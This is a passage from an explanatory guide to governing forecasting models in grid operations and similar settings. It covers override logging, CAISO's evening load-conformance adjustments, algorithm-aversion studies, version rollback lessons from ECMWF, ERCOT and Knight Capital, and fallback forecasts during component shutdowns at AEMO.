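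A **second person's approval** can catch an error that the first person is too committed to see. But it takes time, and in a market that runs every five minutes, the chance to act may pass before the supervisor responds. Frequent requests also encourage supervisors to approve changes without checking them. Approval is best kept for unusually large or long-lasting changes, with smaller ones taking effect at once and a colleague reviewing them later.

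For a grid of this size, a workable scheme might let the operator add or subtract up to 500 megawatts for four hours by giving only a reason. Anything larger would need a supervisor's agreement, except in a declared emergency, when the review would follow within a day. The right thresholds depend on the system, and the organisation should set them from its own past overrides.

### The override log

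In a log entry for the steelworks, the operator might fill in the reason, the purpose, the size of the change and the hours it covers. Software can supply everything else, including the outcome once the meter data arrive.

| Field | Example entry | Question it helps settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Time entered | 16:55 | What could the operator have known, and how long did they have? |
| Model version and run | Version 4.2, 16:45 run | Did the trouble begin with an update? |
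| Period covered | 18:00–22:00 | Which decisions could the change have affected? |
| Untouched forecast for 19:00 | 30,000 MW | What would have happened without the operator? |
| Change and new forecast | +300 MW, 30,300 MW | How far did the operator move it, and which way? |
| Reason | New large load: "steelworks phoned 16:50, furnaces on at 18:00" | Did the operator have a fact that the model lacked? |
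| Purpose | Prediction | Should anyone judge the change by its accuracy? |
| Entered by, approved by | Desk 2 operator; approval not required | Who can explain it, and who had authority? |
| Expiry and renewals | 22:00, none | Has a temporary fix become permanent? |
| Action taken | One gas plant started at 17:40 | What did the change cost or prevent? |
| Actual demand at 19:00 | 30,260 MW | Did the override help? |

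The untouched forecast was 260 megawatts too low and the changed one 40 too high, so the value added was 220. Nobody can calculate this if the software overwrites the original forecast with the changed one. The model should also keep producing untouched forecasts while the override is in force, so that the comparison can continue after the first change.

Even with a complete log, operators can misjudge an override that affected the outcome. When a planner raises a shop's sales forecast, the shop orders more stock, and fuller shelves may increase sales. The higher sales then seem to confirm the planner's prediction, although with the original order the shop might have sold out early and had no record of the customers it lost. Grid operators mostly avoid this problem because few households know the control room's forecast or would change their electricity use because of it.

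A field for the override's purpose is easy to leave out. An operator may raise a forecast because they expect more demand, or because they want spare plants running in case something goes wrong. If they add 300 megawatts for the second reason and it goes unused, the log will show a 300-megawatt forecast error, even though the change did what the operator wanted. California's operators have entered both kinds of change through the same control for years.

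### California's evening adjustment

Operators in California can raise or lower the demand forecast that goes into the real-time markets. CAISO calls this **imbalance conformance**, or load conformance in some of its presentations. CAISO's market monitor gives two broad reasons for it: to make up for inaccuracies in the models, including plants that don't follow their instructions, and to create spare capacity that can increase its output quickly. Rules that CAISO's board approved also allow for errors in renewable energy forecasts, according to RTO Insider's *CAISO Board Approves Forecast Error Measures*.

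The need is greatest around sunrise and sunset. Net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, climbs steeply in the evening as solar output disappears while people are still using plenty of electricity. If it climbs faster than forecast, other plants and batteries have to respond within minutes. When an operator adds 1,000 megawatts to the forecast an hour ahead, the software lines up extra supply that may not be needed but is available if the evening turns out worse than expected.

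The adjustments in these hours grew sharply in 2017 and stayed large for years. CAISO's *Q4 2025 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) reports that the highest hourly average in the evening was just over 1,000 megawatts in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets, about 400 less than a year earlier. The monitor's annual report, published in June 2026, gives a peak of about 1,400 megawatts for all of 2025, also about 400 less than the year before.

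| Period | Evening adjustment, hour-ahead and 15-minute markets | Evening adjustment, 5-minute market |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | about 1,400 MW | about 430 MW |
| October–December 2024 | about 1,400 MW | about 555 MW |
| October–December 2025 | just over 1,000 MW | about 375 MW |

These are averages for the hour of the evening with the largest adjustment, so adjustments on individual days were much higher. Many of the year's extreme evening values came during a short, record-breaking heatwave in late May. The highest morning average, by contrast, rose from about 70 megawatts in 2024 to about 770 in 2025, so operators had not simply started using the control less.

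At the evening peak in 2025, operators added an average of 1,400 megawatts to the forecast in the 15-minute market, but only 430 in the 5-minute market. If they had expected demand to be 1,400 megawatts higher, they would have had little reason to remove 970 of it shortly before delivery. Later information might justify a cut on any one evening, but it is unlikely to justify one on average over a year. Most of the adjustment therefore looks like a way to buy reserve through a control designed for forecasts.

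Other grid operators in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, the real-time market that CAISO runs across much of the western United States, can make the same kind of adjustment. Most of them adjust more in the 5-minute market, where operators would normally correct an imbalance they can see. The monitor described CAISO's own area as an outlier for the size and frequency of its 15-minute adjustments.

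### What the adjustment does to prices

The 15-minute market buys supply for the inflated forecast, so it has to accept more expensive offers and its price rises. By the time the 5-minute market runs, operators have withdrawn much of what they added to the forecast, but the extra supply is still there, so the price falls. According to the monitor, this is one reason why evening electricity costs more in the 15-minute market.

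The effect is easy to miss in broader averages. In the last quarter of 2025, prices in the California region averaged $41.25 per megawatt-hour in the 15-minute market and $41.34 in the 5-minute market, so by that measure they look nearly the same. A monthly review of overrides should therefore compare prices and errors for the hours when people intervened.

Outsiders know about the adjustments because the monitor publishes them. Its quarterly and annual reports chart them by hour, market and grid area, and for California also show their spread and extreme values. The monitor discusses the reports in open calls, and CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring 2026 Q1 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) announced one for 17 September. A routine night-shift adjustment is easier to question when a chart shows that neighbouring grids manage without it.

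The reports give much less information about why operators made each adjustment. The monitor breaks down manual plant orders by logged reason, but it describes the forecast adjustments mainly by size and hour. CAISO's *Extended Day Ahead Market EDAM Performance* (2026) records that in August 2026 a participant named TEA asked for analysis of what drives real-time load conformance and how it affects the market. CAISO replied that it was considering the suggestion for future reports. A log field for the purpose of each adjustment would make that analysis much easier.

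### What happened when CAISO cut back

From late December 2025 to early March 2026, CAISO ran a pilot programme to minimise real-time adjustments and address their root causes. At the April session of its planning forum, CAISO reported that adjustments in peak hours had averaged 50 megawatts in January and February, compared with 1,400 in the same months of 2025. Operators used the control in the hour-ahead process 1.3 percent of the time in January and 0.5 percent in February.

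CAISO found that electricity transfers scheduled in the 15-minute market then matched those in the 5-minute market more closely, as one would expect once the two used similar forecasts. It also measured how much generation could still change its output for the next five-minute interval. In most intervals, the average amount was higher than a year earlier, even though operators had cut nearly all the extra megawatts they used to add. This is good evidence that the old adjustment was larger than needed in those months.

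This is weaker evidence about a hot evening in August, because CAISO described the winter markets as relatively quiet and batteries were supplying more of the evening power. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring update*, reported that net battery output between hours 18 and 23 was about 2,380 megawatts higher across the western market than in the first quarter of 2025. The operators may have needed less reserve than before, or they may have been adding too much all along.

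Lower prices aren't conclusive evidence either. Average 15-minute prices in the California region were 29 percent lower than in the first quarter of 2025, but Hildebrandt, who heads the monitoring department, attributed the fall across the western market mainly to cheaper natural gas. The gas price at one major Californian trading hub fell by 45 percent.

Operators have also reduced a related override in the day-ahead market, where they can raise the forecast before the software searches for extra capacity. The average hourly adjustment fell from 835 megawatts in July 2025 to 125 in July 2026, according to Hildebrandt's August memo, *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026). CAISO made no adjustments in May and used them on only two days in June.

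One likely cause is the imbalance reserve, which CAISO introduced on 1 May 2026. It pays plants to keep capacity available for differences between day-ahead and real-time conditions, which account for much of the uncertainty that operators had been covering by hand. The requirement is highest around the morning and evening solar ramps. From May to July, payments for the reserve totalled about $10.6 million across the three grid areas in the expanded day-ahead market. An organisation can debate that cost, which it can't do when operators pad the forecast and the cost is hidden in the price of electricity.

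But the reserve can't explain the whole decline. Day-ahead adjustments were already minimal between October 2025 and January 2026, months before the product existed, and CAISO credited improvements to its procedures. It has since written down when operators may use the day-ahead override, based on the forecast, the amount of reserve bought and other operational concerns. In June, operators used it for 19 hours over two consecutive days, with a maximum of 810 megawatts, CAISO told the forum's July session. Operators can still use the override on difficult days, but they no longer add to the forecast every evening.

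### Telling a need from a habit

When operators keep overriding a forecast in the same direction, the model owner should treat it as a sign that something is missing. If the model forecasts too low every evening, retraining or a fixed correction should remove the bias. If the forecast is accurate but operators need a margin for surprises, the organisation should calculate how much reserve it wants and buy it openly. If nobody can say what the extra megawatts are for, the original reason for them may no longer apply.

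The log can help show whether an operator is correcting a biased model, adding reserve, or adjusting the forecast out of habit. If the model is biased, actual demand will repeatedly be close to the adjusted forecast. An operator who wants reserve will add more on a day of broken cloud than on a clear day, because solar output is harder to predict. An operator acting out of habit tends to enter the same round number at about the same time, whatever the weather. Habitual adjustments may also differ more between shifts than between clear and cloudy days.

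None of these signs is conclusive, and a deliberate trial gives better evidence. An organisation could withdraw the override on randomly chosen ordinary days, keep an emergency supply ready, and record how much spare capacity remained. Choosing the days at random prevents operators from picking the easy ones. CAISO's pilot compared one winter with the previous one, so its effect is mixed up with changes in batteries and weather. A randomised pilot could have separated them.

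California's evening adjustment seems to have been partly necessary and partly habitual. The gap between the two markets, and the creation of a reserve product for the same sort of uncertainty, point to a real need that the software had not priced. But a cut from 1,400 megawatts to 50, in a winter when the system still had spare flexible generation, suggests the amount had gone too long without a proper review.

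### Why a small control can be worth having

People may refuse to use a model they can't adjust, which is a risk for an organisation that might lock its forecasts because overrides so easily become habits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by paying participants to predict how well students would do on a standardised mathematics test, with pay that depended on accuracy. Participants could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was imperfect.

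Only about a third of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About three-quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, or change half of the forecasts freely. In a second study, which varied the limit, people were about as willing to accept the model with a very small permitted change as with a larger one. They seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount.

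The participants with an adjustable model also made better forecasts, because more of them used the model. This doesn't show that their adjustments improved the model's forecasts. A company whose staff already have to start from the software's figure therefore has less accuracy to gain from making the forecast adjustable, though its staff may be happier with it. In a third study, people who had been able to modify the model were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use a model for later forecasts.

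Two later studies repeated the main test. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion* that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can make limited changes to its output. Influence over the algorithm's inputs had much less effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) mostly confirmed the original result in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, but had some difficulty reproducing it. The basic finding looks sound, but the size of the effect probably depends on the task and the people.

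Letting operators adjust a forecast freely within a narrow band carries little risk. If they can move it by at most 1 percent, they can't make a 30,000-megawatt forecast worse by more than 300 megawatts. But that control is nearly useless against a 2,000-megawatt error, and it would be unfair to blame an operator for failing to fix such an error with it. Operators therefore also need a second route for large corrections, with a confirmation and a stated reason. These experiments show what makes people willing to use a model, but the participants had no power plants to run, and an operator in a control room may have better reasons for wanting to change a forecast.

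### Letting planners tune the model

Some organisations would rather have planners improve the model than correct its forecasts one by one. Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether a say in the model's design makes people more willing to use it. Participants were more willing when they could choose the type of algorithm, but not when they could choose its inputs. Giving them control over both the model's design and its output worked no better than either alone, so an organisation doesn't have to offer every kind of control to gain acceptance.

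Planners can also contribute to accuracy. In *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) asked nearly 700 people, including professional forecasters, to choose models for a set of time series. Some picked directly from a list of forecasts. Others judged whether the data contained a trend or a seasonal pattern, and their answers determined the model.

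People chose forecasting models about as well as a standard statistical procedure, and sometimes better. They were particularly good at avoiding the worst models. Combining their choices with the procedure's worked better than using either alone, and so did pooling the choices of several people. A planner may be poor at predicting next month's exact sales but good at recognizing a seasonal pattern, such as garden chairs selling in summer.

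A tuning control could ask planners about what they are likely to know, such as whether a product is seasonal or a sales jump was a one-off. The software would test the resulting model on past sales it had not used for fitting and show the planner the errors of both the old and new models. If the change goes live, the software should log the old and new settings and keep the old model running alongside the new one for a while. One bad setting can affect every product in a category, and the planner who chose it may not notice for weeks.

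## How is a forecasting model returned to an earlier version?

When forecasts go wrong straight after an update, the obvious remedy is to roll back to the earlier version. This works only if the organisation has kept everything that version needs and the current input data still suit it.

### What a version contains

A working version of a forecasting model includes its trained weights, the numbers that turn inputs into a forecast, and several other parts. People often call the weights alone "the model", but a rollback can fail if any of the other parts isn't also returned to its earlier version.

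| Part | What it does | What can go wrong if it stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Turn inputs into a raw forecast | The faulty model keeps running |
| Code | Prepares the data and runs the calculation | The old weights get inputs in the wrong order |
| Input definitions | Fix the source, unit and timing of each input | The model treats Fahrenheit as Celsius |
| Calibration | Adjusts raw forecasts to match past results | A correction for the new model's bias distorts the old model's forecasts |
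| Alert thresholds | Determine which forecasts call for action | Nurses get far too many alerts, or too few |
| Settings of whatever reads the forecast | Turn forecasts into schedules, orders or reserves | A grid holds too little reserve for the old model's larger errors |

Calibration and thresholds often have to change with the model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) recalibrates the decision trees that refine its rainfall forecasts whenever it upgrades its main weather model. ECMWF also described an upgrade of the global flood forecasts that included a new calibration of the river model and more realistic flood thresholds.

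Suppose a hospital's old model gives 40 of 1,000 patients a risk score above 0.30, the level that triggers an alert. The new model produces lower scores, so the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.15. If an engineer later restores the old weights but not the old threshold, nurses might get alerts for 130 patients instead of 40, even though the patients are no sicker.

When operators restore an earlier version, they should also remove any overrides that corrected errors found only in the newer one. For example, if they have been adding 300 megawatts because version 4.2 of a demand model forecasts too little demand, they should stop when version 4.1 returns. They should keep a 300-megawatt addition for a steelworks, because neither version accounts for the furnaces.

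An organisation can keep the parts together by giving the whole set one version number and recording it with every forecast. ECMWF puts a model identifier in its output files, and in one upgrade the atmospheric model's identifier changed from 151 to 152. Anyone who later finds a fault can use the identifier to identify the affected forecasts.

### Old weights with new inputs

Suppose version 4.1 takes the temperature in Celsius and forecasts 20,000 megawatts plus 300 for each degree. Version 4.2 takes Fahrenheit. Engineers trained it on the same history, so it has learned the same relationship in different units and forecasts about 14,667 megawatts plus 166.67 for each degree. The evening will be 35°C, which is 95°F.

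| Weights in use | Forecast if the feed supplies 35 (Celsius) | Forecast if the feed supplies 95 (Fahrenheit) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1 | 30,500 MW | 48,500 MW |
| Version 4.2 | 20,500 MW | 30,500 MW |

Restoring version 4.1's weights but leaving the Fahrenheit feed in place produces a forecast of 48,500 megawatts, which a simple range check would reject. The opposite mistake, restoring the Celsius feed but leaving version 4.2's weights, produces 20,500 megawatts, which is more dangerous because it could be mistaken for demand on a mild night. The first mistake can also go unnoticed with a neural network, because its forecasts may level off at temperatures beyond those in its training data.

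A common test is to save some inputs with the old version's forecasts for them, then check that the restored version produces the same forecasts. But the saved inputs are in Celsius, so version 4.1 would pass this test and still fail on the live feed. Engineers also need to run the restored version on live data and compare its forecasts with recent demand.

Upgrades can change a data convention by accident. When ECMWF released a new version of its AI weather model in May 2026, users noticed that the map grid now began at 0° longitude instead of 180° west. A program that found places by counting columns would have picked a point halfway round the world. In the ECMWF forum thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (2026), staff called the change an unintended side effect. They restored the old convention from the next morning's 06:00 UTC run but kept the new model, because only the format was wrong.

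### Preparing the way back

Engineers do most of the work of a rollback before they release the new version. They first store a complete copy of the current version, including the software libraries it depends on, where nobody can alter it. They also calculate and record a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. Then they should restore the copy on a spare machine, because an untested backup may be missing a file.

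Next they run the new version beside the old one, on the same live data but with no effect on decisions. Weather services do this routinely. ECMWF has run a release candidate every day shortly after the live forecast, and the British Met Office's *Changes & Updates* describes a plan to turn "Parallel Suite 47" into "Operational Suite 47" on 21 January 2026.

A silent run lets an organisation abandon a version without undoing any decisions. Ward told people evaluating a new version of the main US global weather model that the modelling centre was withdrawing it because of "unacceptable synoptic behavior", meaning faults in its large-scale weather patterns. Even a repaired version should be tested again. After correcting a coding error in a forecast blend, the National Weather Service (2020) restarted its 30-day stability test on 10 January 2020.

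Small losses of accuracy take weeks to detect. Suppose the daily difference between two versions' percentage errors has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and is independent from day to day. After 36 days, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5 ÷ √36, or 0.25 points. If the new version is half a point worse, that gap is two standard errors, just large enough to distinguish from chance.

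A silent run can't show how operators, stock or patients will respond to the new forecasts, so the next step is to use the new version for a small share of cases. A retailer might try it in 5 percent of its shops, chosen at random. This trial may still miss rare faults. If a fault affects one forecast in 500 at random, a trial of 1,000 forecasts has about a 14 percent chance of missing it.

A grid operator with one forecast for total demand can't easily test a new version on 5 percent of that demand, but it can limit the trial by zone or time. A trial that ends with a return to the old version tests both the release and the return. The National Weather Service (2022) planned two 24-hour trials of a new supercomputer, on 1 and 14 June, in which the new system would run live operations before the old arrangement was restored.

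Finally, the model owner sets the thresholds that will trigger a return to the earlier version. Setting them beforehand stops the people who built the new version from explaining away each bad result. A grid operator might start with the following thresholds.

| Sign of trouble | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible forecast | One result outside 15,000–45,000 MW | Software rejects it and restores the old version |
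| Large disagreement between versions | More than 1,500 MW in three runs in a row | The operator checks both against recent demand and calls the duty engineer |
| Lasting loss of accuracy | Average error half a point worse over 36 days | The model owner decides whether to roll back or retrain |

Disagreement between versions doesn't alone show which one is wrong, so it should prompt a check, not an automatic switch. The model owner normally orders a rollback, but at night the duty engineer needs standing authority to order one once a trigger has been passed. Otherwise, the preparation for a rollback will be wasted while someone tries to reach the owner.

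### Making the switch and finding its effects

An engineer stops further releases, restores the complete earlier version and records the exact time. Someone then checks that the software making the decisions has received the restored forecast, because a control room screen can show the earlier version as selected while other systems still receive forecasts from the version it replaced.

*Market Price Correction* (Drake, 2025), a paper for the board of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a failed switch between forecasts on 14 October 2025. Control room staff saw an abnormal spike in an external short-term demand forecast and chose to use ERCOT's internal forecast instead. A bug blocked the switch, and the spike went into the calculation of how much power to generate. Staff were switching between two forecasts rather than two versions of one model, but both require the same action from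 the software.

The error affected prices from 8:10 to 9:15 that evening, and prices were high across the system for the first five minutes. ERCOT did not identify the problem until 23 October and fixed the bug five days later. The operators had noticed the bad forecast and made a sensible decision. An automatic comparison between the selected forecast and the one in the dispatch calculation could have shown them within minutes that their decision had not taken effect.

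ERCOT found the fault after its two-business-day deadline for correcting prices itself had passed, but it could still ask its board to correct them if it warned the market within 30 days. ERCOT's *Potential Price Correction* (2025) reported that the largest estimated effect on any one company was about $140,000. On 9 December the board approved new prices, which could change payments but not the electricity that plants had already generated. ERCOT's *Board-Approved Price Correction* (2025) announced revised statements on 17 December, 64 days after the error.

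Staff who roll back a model therefore also have to find the decisions made on its bad forecasts. They should mark these decisions in the records and sort them by what can still be changed. A shop can cancel an order that hasn't left the warehouse, and a hospital can reassess a patient whom the model wrongly scored as low risk. The search is easier if the records show which forecast was in use. ERCOT's *Identified issue resolved for reports containing hourly solar forecast* (2025) mentions an "In Use Flag" that marks the selected model in hourly wind and solar reports.

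Users need to know when the fault started and ended, which forecasts it affected and what to do with saved copies. ECMWF says on its page of known problems with European flood forecasts that an archiving error shifted some historical river data by six hours. It also tells users to disregard anything they downloaded since 2018 with one faulty tool. Users need this second warning because a model trained on the misplaced data could carry the error into new forecasts even after the source was repaired.

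Restoring an earlier version may not fix the problem. In July 2015, the Canadian team that runs GeoMet, a weather data service, went back to the version from before the previous week's changes. Robinson (2015) told users that the team still had problems sending some files, notably for precipitation. Either the update was not the only cause or the rollback was incomplete. An engineer who expects a rollback to work may stop investigating too soon.

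### How Knight Capital made its losses worse

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made a faulty software release worse by trying to undo it. The software was an order router, not a forecasting component. It sent orders to buy or sell shares to trading venues, often in smaller pieces. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

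Knight began installing new code in stages on 27 July 2012. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and no procedure required a second person to check. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" started the new function on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

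Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. When the eighth server activated Power Peg on 1 August 2012, the program kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders still arrived with the reused flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight lost more than $460 million and agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

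Knight had restored the old code but not the old meaning of the flag. An engineer makes the same mistake by restoring model weights trained on Celsius data when the feed supplies Fahrenheit. If Knight had removed the new code from one server first and watched the result, it might have seen the danger before changing the other six. Disconnecting the router would have been safer still, but the Commission found that technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to do so.

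Before the market opened that day, starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A numerical trigger is equally useless if nobody reads the messages it sends.

### When the old version has gone stale

An old version of a forecasting model can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it. ECMWF runs AI weather models that start from its main physics-based model's estimate of the current atmosphere. Before ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model in May 2026, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry tested the AI models on two months of estimates from the upgraded system (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026).

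The main model's forecasts improved. But forecasts from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and version 1.1 of ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, got worse, although the weights of these models had not changed. Forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet changed little. The models whose forecasts got worse had all had a final round of training called fine-tuning, which usually improves forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to the exact data it starts from.

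ECMWF trained AIFS version 2 partly on prototype data from its upgraded physics-based model and released the two together. If version 2 had failed, returning only AIFS to version 1.1 would have made it less accurate, because it would have run on data from the upgraded model. Rolling back both would have lost the improvement to the physics-based model. When two components depend on each other, their owners should test rolling them back together.

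Dataset shift, a change in the world that makes new data differ from the training data, has a similar effect. California's fast-growing large loads are one example. Suppose new data centres have added 900 megawatts of demand since engineers trained version 4.1. If version 4.2 now forecasts 500 megawatts too high, rolling back to version 4.1 would make the forecast 900 megawatts too low. Continuing to run version 4.1 in the background after its replacement would let operators see this error before they had to choose between the two versions.

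Repairing the new version can be better than returning to the old one when engineers understand the faults and most of the new forecasts are sound. The US weather service found several errors in version 5.0 of its National Blend of Models, which combines many forecasts. The errors included a bug in a severe-storm index and a missing time step in its text bulletins. Michaud (2026), in *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models to Version 5.0 Bug Fix*, announced a corrected version for 18 June instead of a return to the old one.

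The service also planned to postpone the repair if dangerous weather was likely that day. This is a good rule for planned changes, since even a small one can go wrong, but it would be a poor rule for an emergency rollback, because a badly wrong forecast can do the most harm in dangerous weather.

### Models that keep learning

Some models update their weights daily or even hourly, so there may be no obvious earlier version to restore. The organisation has to create one by saving regular snapshots. If a faulty meter starts sending bad readings on Monday and someone finds out on Thursday, the weights in Wednesday's snapshot have already been trained on those readings, so engineers need to restore Sunday's.

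Operators should stop the model from learning before they restore an earlier version, or it may learn from the same bad readings again. After repairing the data, they can train the restored model on the clean readings from Monday onward, which recovers most of what it should have learned in the meantime.

Operators should decide how long to keep snapshots based on how long faults take to find. ERCOT took nine days to identify a fault, so seven daily snapshots would not have been enough. Also keeping one snapshot a month for a year would cost little and allow recovery from errors that stay hidden much longer.

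A bad forecast can also distort later training data. If it leads a shop to order too little and sell out, the recorded sales will be lower than the actual demand. Restoring last week's weights won't help for long if the model is then trained on those figures. Engineers should therefore also use the records of bad decisions to identify which days' data to correct or leave out.

### When the provider controls the version

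Many organisations receive forecasts from a model that runs on someone else's computers. On 26 May 2026, the Meteorological Service of Canada (2026) switched all products derived from its global weather model to a new version of that model. Before a February upgrade, NASA's Global Modeling and Assimilation Office (GMAO, 2026) warned users to expect a break in many data fields and slightly less accurate temperatures in the far north, especially over Greenland. A research station in Greenland that preferred the old version could not have restored it on NASA's computers.

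Operators have even less choice when a provider withdraws a model or data stream. On 25 May 2026, a user of a NASA data forum asked in *GMAO_FP ancillary data missing* (savakeva_env, 2026) why the latest file was five days old. A week later, support staff replied that the stream had been due to end permanently on 31 May and named a replacement. *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (Michaud, 2026) gave notice that the US weather service would retire several older forecasting systems on 6 October 2026. A company that planned to return to one of these systems in an emergency would have needed a new plan.

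When a model runs on the provider's servers, only the provider can restore an earlier version. The deployer's model owner can tell staff to stop using the new forecasts, but can require the provider to restore the old version only if the contract gives that right. A useful contract would let the deployer stay on a fixed version, and would require the provider to give 30 days' notice of updates and keep the old version available for 90 days afterwards. It would also name someone at the provider who can order a return at any hour, and set a deadline for carrying it out. Who pays for harm from an update is a separate legal question.

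Some providers already offer a more stable version to users who need one. GMAO's *GEOS Near-Real Time Data Products* describes one data stream that changes as the system improves and another that uses a "semi-frozen" system for continuity. The second suits a deployer whose thresholds and downstream software would take a lot of work to adjust, though a frozen model can become outdated.

Deployers can also check for unannounced updates. If a hosted model accepts the deployer's inputs, staff can send it the same saved set every morning and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ and the model should give repeatable results, it has probably changed. Deployers who receive only a finished weather forecast cannot run this test, so they have to rely on version identifiers and comparisons with other forecasts.

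If the provider will not promise to restore an earlier version, a second forecast source gives the deployer some of the same protection. ERCOT develops several demand forecasts and has two vendors each for wind and solar. On the evening of the price spike, its operators needed only a working switch to change to an internal forecast, without asking an outside supplier to restore anything.

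## How is a forecasting component shut down safely?

A forecast is still needed after a forecasting component is shut down. If a grid's demand model is shut down at 14:00, the market software still has to set each plant's output at 14:05, and it will use some figure for demand whether or not anyone has chosen one. People therefore need to decide what will replace the component long before they have to shut it down.

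### The ladder of fallbacks

The table lists five common fallbacks, roughly from the least disruptive to the most.

| Fallback | Example on a power grid | When it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last good forecast | This morning's forecast for the afternoon | The gap is short and the forecast covers many hours | Conditions change while the forecast stays the same |
| Simple rule | Demand at the same hour yesterday | Demand follows a regular pattern | Yesterday was a holiday, or today is much hotter |
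| Older model | The previous version, still running in the background | The fault is in the new version | Both versions read the same bad data |
| Manual forecast | A forecaster starts from a similar past day and adjusts it | Something unusual is happening | It takes time, and the forecaster may be out of practice |
| Suspended decision | The market stops setting prices | No figure is good enough to act on | Nobody takes over the work that the decision did |

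The last good forecast needs an age limit, which an organisation can set from its own records. Suppose a forecast's typical error is 3 percent when it is 6 hours old and 5 percent when it is 24 hours old, rising steadily in between. If using yesterday's demand as the forecast typically gives an error of 4 percent, the old forecast is the better choice until it is 15 hours old. The same comparison can determine the order of the other fallbacks, and that order will differ from one forecast to another.

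The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the electricity market in the country's eastern and southern states, uses a similar series of fallback forecasts for wind and solar farms. A farm may submit its own forecast of what it can generate five minutes ahead. If that is missing, AEMO uses a forecast from its own systems, described in *Australian Wind Energy Forecasting System (AWEFS) and Australian Solar Energy Forecasting System* (2023). New farms lack the data to train those systems, so AEMO starts with a simpler model that converts wind speed or sunlight into output using a fixed curve. If that model's inputs are bad, AEMO uses the farm's latest measured output as the forecast.

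AEMO had to rely on measured output overnight after its forecasting systems failed on 11 March 2025. Corbet (2025) found in *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025* that the last normal forecast was for 16:00 and that service reportedly returned at 09:40 the next morning. About 3,668 megawatts of available generation switched to this fallback. Farms that sent their own forecasts seemed unaffected, but they temporarily lost AEMO's systems as a backup. WattClarity's *Solar and wind forecasting systems experience 4 hour outage* (2026) records another failure of the same systems on 10 November 2026.

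Measured output works quite well as a fallback forecast because it is updated every five minutes. If solar output falls steadily by 1,200 megawatts in the hour before sunset, each forecast is about 100 megawatts too high, whereas one frozen at the start of the hour would be 1,200 megawatts too high by the end. Measured output works less well when a farm's output is being limited. If a congested power line holds a wind farm to 40 megawatts when the wind could supply 100, its measured output is 40, so the fallback can keep the farm at 40 after the congestion ends.

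On 1 March 2022, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) lost its remote measurements from Tasmania's electricity networks. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2022), AEMO announced the problem at 12:40 and two minutes later asked TasNetworks, the local network operator, to take over responsibility for the security of the power system. AEMO suspended the market from 12:40 and later replaced the prices with figures from a schedule for such occasions. Because the schedule and the procedure for handing over to TasNetworks already existed, staff did not have to invent a price or find someone to run the system while they could not see what it was doing.

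### What counts as a safe state

Stopping a forecasting component is not enough to make it safe, because the software that depends on it may be left with its last number, a blank or a zero. The component is in a **safe state** only when its output no longer reaches any decision, either a tested fallback supplies the figure or a rule suspends the decision, and everyone who uses the forecast knows which source is in use.

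A fallback figure that is safe for one decision can be dangerous for another. If AEMO withdraws a wind or solar forecast because it is badly wrong, the figure used to assess power reserves up to eight days ahead becomes 0 megawatts unless staff enter another. Planners using that zero may arrange more supply than they need, but they have time to cancel it, whereas a zero in the five-minute market takes effect before anyone can correct it.

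On 19 August 2025, a software update at a company that supplies forecasts for wind and solar farms wrongly set the forecasts of 34 plants to zero between 11:45 and 12:15, according to the official notice that McArdle (2025) quotes in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*. The market software gave those plants a target of zero and scheduled others to meet demand. But these farms may generate freely unless the software caps them, which it normally does when a farm's target is below its forecast. Both figures were zero, so no cap applied and many farms kept generating as before.

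The result was a surplus of about 1,550 megawatts. The grid's frequency, which rises when supply exceeds demand, reached 50.21 hertz, above the normal upper limit of 50.15. According to WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), the provider then withdrew all its forecasts, and AEMO's software automatically switched to its own. AEMO also bought more of the services that lower frequency, and the frequency settled after about 19 minutes. AEMO's own forecasts had been available throughout, but the software did not use them while the provider was still sending forecasts.

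### When a stopped feed looks normal

A feed can also stop without anyone noticing. Suppose the market software reads the latest demand forecast from a database every five minutes. If the model crashes just after producing its 14:00 forecast, the database still returns that forecast at midnight. Each request succeeds, so no error message appears. The control room screen may even show the current time beside the forecast, if it displays when the software fetched it instead of when the model produced it.

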